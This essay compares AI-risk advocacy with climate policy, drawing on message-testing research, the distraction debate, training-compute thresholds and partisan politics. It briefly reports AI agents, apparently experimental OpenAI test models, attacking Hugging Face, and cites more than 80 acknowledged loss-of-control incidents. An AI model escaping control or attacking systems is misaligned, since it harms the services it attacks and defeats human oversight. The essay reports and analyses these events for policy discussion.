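Trippenbach and colleagues think that talk of extinction is a poor way to build public pressure. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

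| Theme | Overall result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Strongest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Strong, and the most consistent | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Weak | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Weak, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Weakest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

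The method ranks the themes, so one of the six has to come last even if all are persuasive. Nobody in the test signed a petition or called a representative. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the strongest theme might not produce much political demand. In the study's favour, the people who wrote it write as members of the AI safety community whom warnings of extinction had moved to act.

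They suggest the result was weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The test did not examine any of these explanations. The first resembles the theory that dire warnings drive people into denial, which later climate experiments did little to support.

The third is more plausible. Polls cited in the paper found about as much concern about losing control of AI (around 60%) as about jobs (57%) and relationships (60%), so people do worry about it but seem readier to act on other things. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed opinion about nuclear war. They say it did so because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By that reasoning, a real attack by AI agents should make loss of control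 easier to imagine, and the one on Hugging Face came nine months after their test.

### Whom the warnings served

Critics accused the 2023 signers of helping the industry. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, objected that talk of extinction made the companies' products sound more powerful and drew attention away from the damage those products were already doing. Others, including Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, suspected that the leading firms wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

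By 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated campaign tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which was much higher throughout. This is fairly good evidence against the distraction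 charge for the public, but it doesn't show what happens in a legislature, where time spent on extinction leaves less for other issues.

The evidence on companies' motives is mixed. Trump asked, as a taunt, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is also a reason to doubt that the warnings were a sales pitch, as is the fall in share prices that followed them. California's law also fits poorly with the theory about smaller rivals, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the companies that asked for government oversight in September got an accord under which they police themselves, and OpenAI had opposed a binding bill two years earlier. Some people who gave the warnings had nothing to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field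 who left Google in 2023 and spoke publicly about the dangers.

### A threshold nobody can measure

People who look to climate policy for lessons often start with the 2°C limit, because it gave campaigners something to hold governments to. Laboratory games run by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg provide some support for this. Groups usually cooperated to avoid a disaster when they knew exactly where the threshold was, and usually failed when they did not.

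Both essays on climate and AI are still wary of thresholds. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, the campaigner recalls how people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain that all was not lost. Second Thoughts argues that any numerical limit, such as a ban on models with more than a trillion parameters, would be arbitrary. It accepts that AI has one real threshold, the point at which a system could escape human control, but nobody knows where that is.

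European and Californian legislators both based the thresholds in their AI laws on the number of calculations used in training, because developers can count them in advance. But that number is a proxy for what a model can do, and better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of calculations. A threshold based on calculations would therefore weaken as methods improved, whereas a 2°C limit means the same thing every year. "Loss of control" is no easier to use as a threshold. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such incidents, none of which led to a catastrophe, so advocates who treat the first loss of control as the end would face the same problem as those who treated 1.5°C that way.

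### Planners and procedures

Another lesson is to recruit institutions that already plan for worst cases. They were of limited use in climate policy because they planned only a few years or decades ahead, and extreme warming was further off. Amodei's timeframe of 6 to 12 months is well within the period that military plans cover, so this lesson should apply better to AI.

Security officials have become involved, but they tend to see AI as a contest. Clayton's task force exists to keep America ahead. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI was the main battleground of global technological competition and that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order, according to RTL Today. In climate policy, defence ministries did not worry that a rival would gain an advantage by warming the planet faster. Planners who fear losing a race may reasonably conclude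 that their own country should speed up, which is the opposite of what people warning about loss of control want.

Planners may be more helpful with adaptation, which climate campaigners treated as surrender for years. *Notes from the other existential risk* criticizes the resulting delay. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also prepare to absorb the harm. Iceland's planning for the collapse of an ocean current is a climate example. Such preparation can help with cyberattacks, but not with a disaster that leaves no survivors.

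Advocates can also try to make the risk part of an official procedure. A president can easily undo a procedure that rests on executive action, as happened with the US carbon value and Biden's AI order. The European and Californian rules are statutes, so opponents would have to amend or override them in public. The signers of the Paris Call also committed to a common framework for testing models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

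AI regulators have an advantage here over climate officials, because they have to deal with only a handful of leading companies rather than billions of emitters. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests what a reporting procedure could add. But climate officials could put a price, however disputed, on a tonne of carbon dioxide, and AI risk has no comparable unit to enter into an appraisal.

### Present harms and party politics

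AI research most directly supports the advice to lead with present harms, which Trippenbach and colleagues tested. *Notes from the other existential risk* also cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job loss and 27% about rogue AI, and reports that a call about children drew the loudest applause at a UN meeting on AI governance. Second Thoughts recommends one broad movement, arguing that growing AI capability drives all the harms, large and small.

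Climate experience gives reasons for caution. In experiments, a case for climate policy based on jobs did no better than one based on risk, and it gave legislators no reason to act where there were no jobs to gain. Similarly, a law protecting teenagers from chatbots would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. Bonta's lawsuit suggests a way around this, because he is using a general law against deceptive business practices to challenge how the company runs those tests.

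AI safety policy also has a harder time offering immediate benefits than climate policy does. Clean energy eventually became cheap enough that people would buy it for its price, but Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be more profitable than unsafe AI.

The last lesson is to avoid becoming one party's cause, and by September 2026 that was already difficult. Trump accused Democrats of stoking fears about AI and listed those fears with climate change as hoaxes. Basu said he was rewriting a complicated debate in partisan terms. Bonta is a Democrat, and Republican voters had tended to grow more doubtful about climate change when prominent Democrats spoke up.

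The parties are closer on AI than on climate, though. The loudest warnings in September came from company executives, and ABC News reports that Altman regularly talks to lawmakers of both parties. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions even though the United States did not sign. In the message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest people.
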